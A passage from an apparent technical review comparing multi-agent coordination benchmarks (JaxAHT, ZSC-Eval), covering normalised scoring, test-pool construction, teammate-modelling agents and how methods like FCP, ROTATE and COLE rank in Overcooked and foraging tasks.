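| What is trained | Four easier tasks | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| A pool of teammates | 165 million | 330 million |
| An ego agent on that pool | 30 million | 60 million |
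| Pool and ego agent together (ROTATE, TrajeDi, COLE) | 195 million | 390 million |

These budgets equalise the amount of play, but not computing time or pool size. Some methods do more calculation per step, and the researchers tuned pool size separately for each method.

### Scores as a share of what was possible

*JaxAHT* divides the ego agent's return with each test teammate by an estimate of the best response's return with the same teammate. *ZSC-Eval* introduced this measure under the name best-response proximity. It matters when teammates differ in skill, as in this invented example:

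| Teammate | Best possible return | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 200 | 180 (0.90) | 150 (0.75) |
| Weak | 40 | 10 (0.25) | 38 (0.95) |
| Average | – | 95 (0.575) | 94 (0.85) |

Agent X has the higher average return, although it wastes most of what the weak teammate makes possible. The normalised score puts agent Y well ahead. With M_k again for the best response's return, which has to be positive here, the score is

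$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{J(\theta,k)}{M_k}=1-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{regret}(\theta,k)}{M_k}$$

so it is one minus the average regret, with each regret measured as a share of what was possible. Dividing by M_k also removes the extra weight that teammates with large payoffs have in a plain average.

*ZSC-Eval* split its test partners into a more skilled and a less skilled half. Agents achieved a smaller share of the possible return with the more skilled half, and enlarging the training pool helped less with that half. Raw returns would hide this pattern. The paper's explanation is that current methods don't produce enough different experts to train with.

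The normalised score is still a uniform average over teammates, so, like the training objective, it can hide a complete failure with one of them. *ZSC-Eval* uses a version that averages only the middle half of the scores to make its results more stable, so an agent could fail completely with four of 20 partners and still get a perfect score.

### How researchers build a test pool

Near-duplicates skew a test pool just as they skew a training pool. If the pool lacks some kind of behaviour, an agent can fail with co-players that behave that way without lowering its score.

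Some of the teammates in *JaxAHT* follow hand-written rules. One forager waits until its partner is next to food before coming to help, and one cook only fetches onions and puts them in pots. Others come from four training methods: independent learners in self-play, BRDiv, its extension LBRDiv, and CoMeDi. Overcooked and foraging also have teammates based on recorded human play. The foraging recordings cover 1,299 games by people recruited online.

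To check whether these teammates require different responses, the researchers trained a specialist for each and paired every specialist with every teammate. Specialists mostly did best with their own teammate, so most teammates do require different responses. Some of the responses overlapped, particularly for teammates trained in the same way.

*ZSC-Eval* generates its test partners by giving each one extra rewards for particular events, much as hidden-utility self-play (HSP) does for training. Every partner also keeps the ordinary game reward, which discourages sabotage. From as many as 194 candidates, the method then picks up to 30 whose best responses differ. It describes each best response by how often certain events occur when it plays, and calculates the similarity K_ij between responses i and j from these counts. The diversity of a group is the determinant of the matrix of similarities.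 For two responses with their counts scaled so that each has a similarity of 1 with itself, this is

$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}=1-c^2$$

where c is the similarity between them. Two identical responses give zero and two unrelated ones give 1, so a duplicate adds nothing. Comparing the responses instead of the partners avoids counting two partners as different when the same behaviour suits both. The pool also includes half-trained copies of the chosen partners.

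The choice of test partners can change which method appears best. *ZSC-Eval* ranked five methods by their scores with 145 people and used rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, to compare this ranking with those from three kinds of artificial partner.

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| *ZSC-Eval*'s own partners | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Imitators of people | 0.90 | 0.60 |
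| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The sample is small, with only five methods in two kitchens, and the rankings agree more easily because self-play came last in all of them. The results still give good reason to distrust tests that use only self-play agents.

### Agents that model their teammates

One half of the *JaxAHT* study holds the pool fixed and varies the agent. It trains three agents on a pool from FCP and again on one from CoMeDi. The baseline is a recurrent agent trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The other two are LIAM, which learns to reconstruct what its co-player sees and does, and MeLIBA, which builds a more elaborate summary of the co-player.

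In both foraging tasks, the three agents did about equally well. In the Overcooked kitchens, MeLIBA did substantially better than the other two, and LIAM also beat PPO in Cramped Room. In Mini Hanabi, both modelling agents did markedly worse than PPO. The paper is inconsistent about how much the pool matters. According to its text, MeLIBA's advantage in Overcooked holds for both pools, but according to the results caption, modelling helps only with diverse pools such as CoMeDi's. The researchers tuned all three agents only on FCP partners, so the settings may suit the CoMeDi pool less well.

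They suggest that modelling helps in Overcooked because the cooks take on complementary roles. An agent should fetch onions if its partner delivers the soup, and deliver the soup if its partner fetches onions, so the best response changes sharply from partner to partner. They think that in the other games a recurrent agent learns what it needs from reward alone, and that the extra objective interferes.

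This explanation is a hypothesis, because the study didn't vary the roles within one game and the games differ in many other respects. Its second half also fits poorly with the original LIAM, whose encoder learns only from its own loss and so isn't trained on two objectives. A likelier problem there is that nothing trains the encoder to retain information that is useful for earning reward but not for reconstructing the teammate's view.

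The foraging result differs from that of Papoudakis and colleagues, whose LIAM agent clearly beat a plain recurrent agent. Their agent saw only a small part of a larger grid, so it gained more from knowing where an unseen co-player was. They also trained for 10 million steps, compared with 30 million in JaxAHT. If the plain agent's disadvantage came mainly from slow learning, as their results suggested, longer training and careful tuning should shrink it.

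### No single best pool

The other half of the study compares seven ways of making the pool. No method came first in every task, but ROTATE, FCP and CoMeDi were the strongest overall, and each came first in at least one. TrajeDi was also competitive.

FCP's result is surprising because researchers developed many of the later methods in the belief that pools like FCP's were not diverse enough, and FCP scored well below ROTATE in all six games in the ROTATE experiments. *JaxAHT* suggests that earlier comparisons controlled training budgets less strictly. According to an earlier abstract of *JaxAHT*, preliminary runs reproduced the established rankings, so the full study's tuning and equal budgets may explain why its results differ. Its corresponding author, Caroline Wang, has no obvious reason to favor FCP, since she is also the first author of the ROTATE paper.

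The test pool may have helped FCP a little, because FCP trains with independent learners saved at different stages, and the pool also includes independent learners. CoMeDi has the same kind of advantage. ROTATE does not, which makes its result somewhat more impressive. BRDiv and LBRDiv were also tested with teammates of their own kind, but neither was among the leaders.

On average, the seven methods did worse on the larger foraging grid than on the smaller one. The researchers attribute this to the compute needed to train many policies at once. If 165 million steps are split among a pool of 16 separately trained policies, each gets only about 10 million.

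#### Extra weight for incompatible partners

Cooperative open-ended learning (COLE) is the only method in the benchmark designed to weight co-players unequally. It grows a population, records which members work well together, and trains each new policy mostly with the members that are hardest to cooperate with. In *Cooperative Open-ended Learning Framework for Zero-shot Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that this process converges to a strategy that is the best partner for all the others, and reported that COLE beat the best existing methods in Overcooked.

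COLE did less well in later comparisons. It was often the weakest method in *JaxAHT*, and *ZSC-Eval* ranked it fifth or sixth of seven in 17 of 27 comparisons. To save time, *ZSC-Eval* used a slightly modified version that ranked partners by reward instead of using the Shapley value, which measures how much each member contributes on average to the groups it could join.

COLE's results depend heavily on the test partners. In *ZSC-Eval*'s comparison of five methods, COLE came second in Coordination Ring and first in Counter Circuit with self-play agents as partners, but fourth in both kitchens with people. *JaxAHT* likewise found that COLE did best with independent learners. This is probably because every policy in COLE's population learns only by maximising return, so the population contains only conventions that ordinary training finds, and giving more weight to the most incompatible members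 can't add others.

This is weak evidence about weighting, because COLE also differs from FCP in how it builds its population, and the benchmark did not train an agent on COLE's finished population with equal weights. It also left out MEP with its prioritised sampling and the worst-case weights of Villin and colleagues.

Using a pool at all may matter more than the choice of pool. In a football task where three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, *ZSC-Eval* reports a normalised score of 0.20 for self-play and scores between 0.75 and 0.81 for the five pool methods, whose confidence intervals overlap widely.

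### Specialists that lose to generalists

*JaxAHT* estimates the best possible return with a test teammate as the highest return that any of its specialists achieved with that teammate. Each specialist trained for 10 million steps. For some of the hand-written foragers, the paper could calculate the optimum exactly. The benchmark's agents sometimes beat the estimates, occasionally by a wide margin, even though they had never trained with the test teammates.

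No agent can outscore a true best response when paired with the same partner, so those specialists had not learned to play as well as possible. The researchers think that training with varied teammates teaches skills that are hard to learn with a difficult one. For example, a specialist paired with the cook who only fills pots delivers nothing until it has learned to fetch a dish, collect the soup and carry it to the counter. An agent trained with a pool may already have learned this with easier partners. But the benchmark's agents also trained for three to six times as many steps as the specialists, and the study doesn't separate the effect of varied teammates from that of longer training.

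Each agent's return with a teammate is divided by the estimate for that teammate, so an estimate that is too low raises every agent's benchmark score with that teammate. It doesn't change which agent did best with the teammate, but it gives the teammate more weight in the average.

The consequences are more serious for methods that use regret to guide training. If the estimate for a difficult teammate is too low, minimax-regret training gives that teammate too little weight, and a generator like ROTATE's learns to produce easier teammates. Methods such as BRDiv, which reward a teammate for doing well with its own best response, would also undervalue teammates that are hard to learn with.

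*JaxAHT* recommends that anyone proposing such a method examine how sensitive it is to these errors. It also suggests starting the search for a best response from an agent that is already generally capable. In ROTATE, a natural choice would be a copy of the current ego agent. Starting the specialist from that copy and keeping its best version should usually prevent what apparently happened in Asymmetric Advantages, where the specialist ended up a worse partner than the agent it was meant to beat.

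The uniform-pool objective doesn't need these estimates, because maximising the average return over a fixed pool also minimises the average regret.
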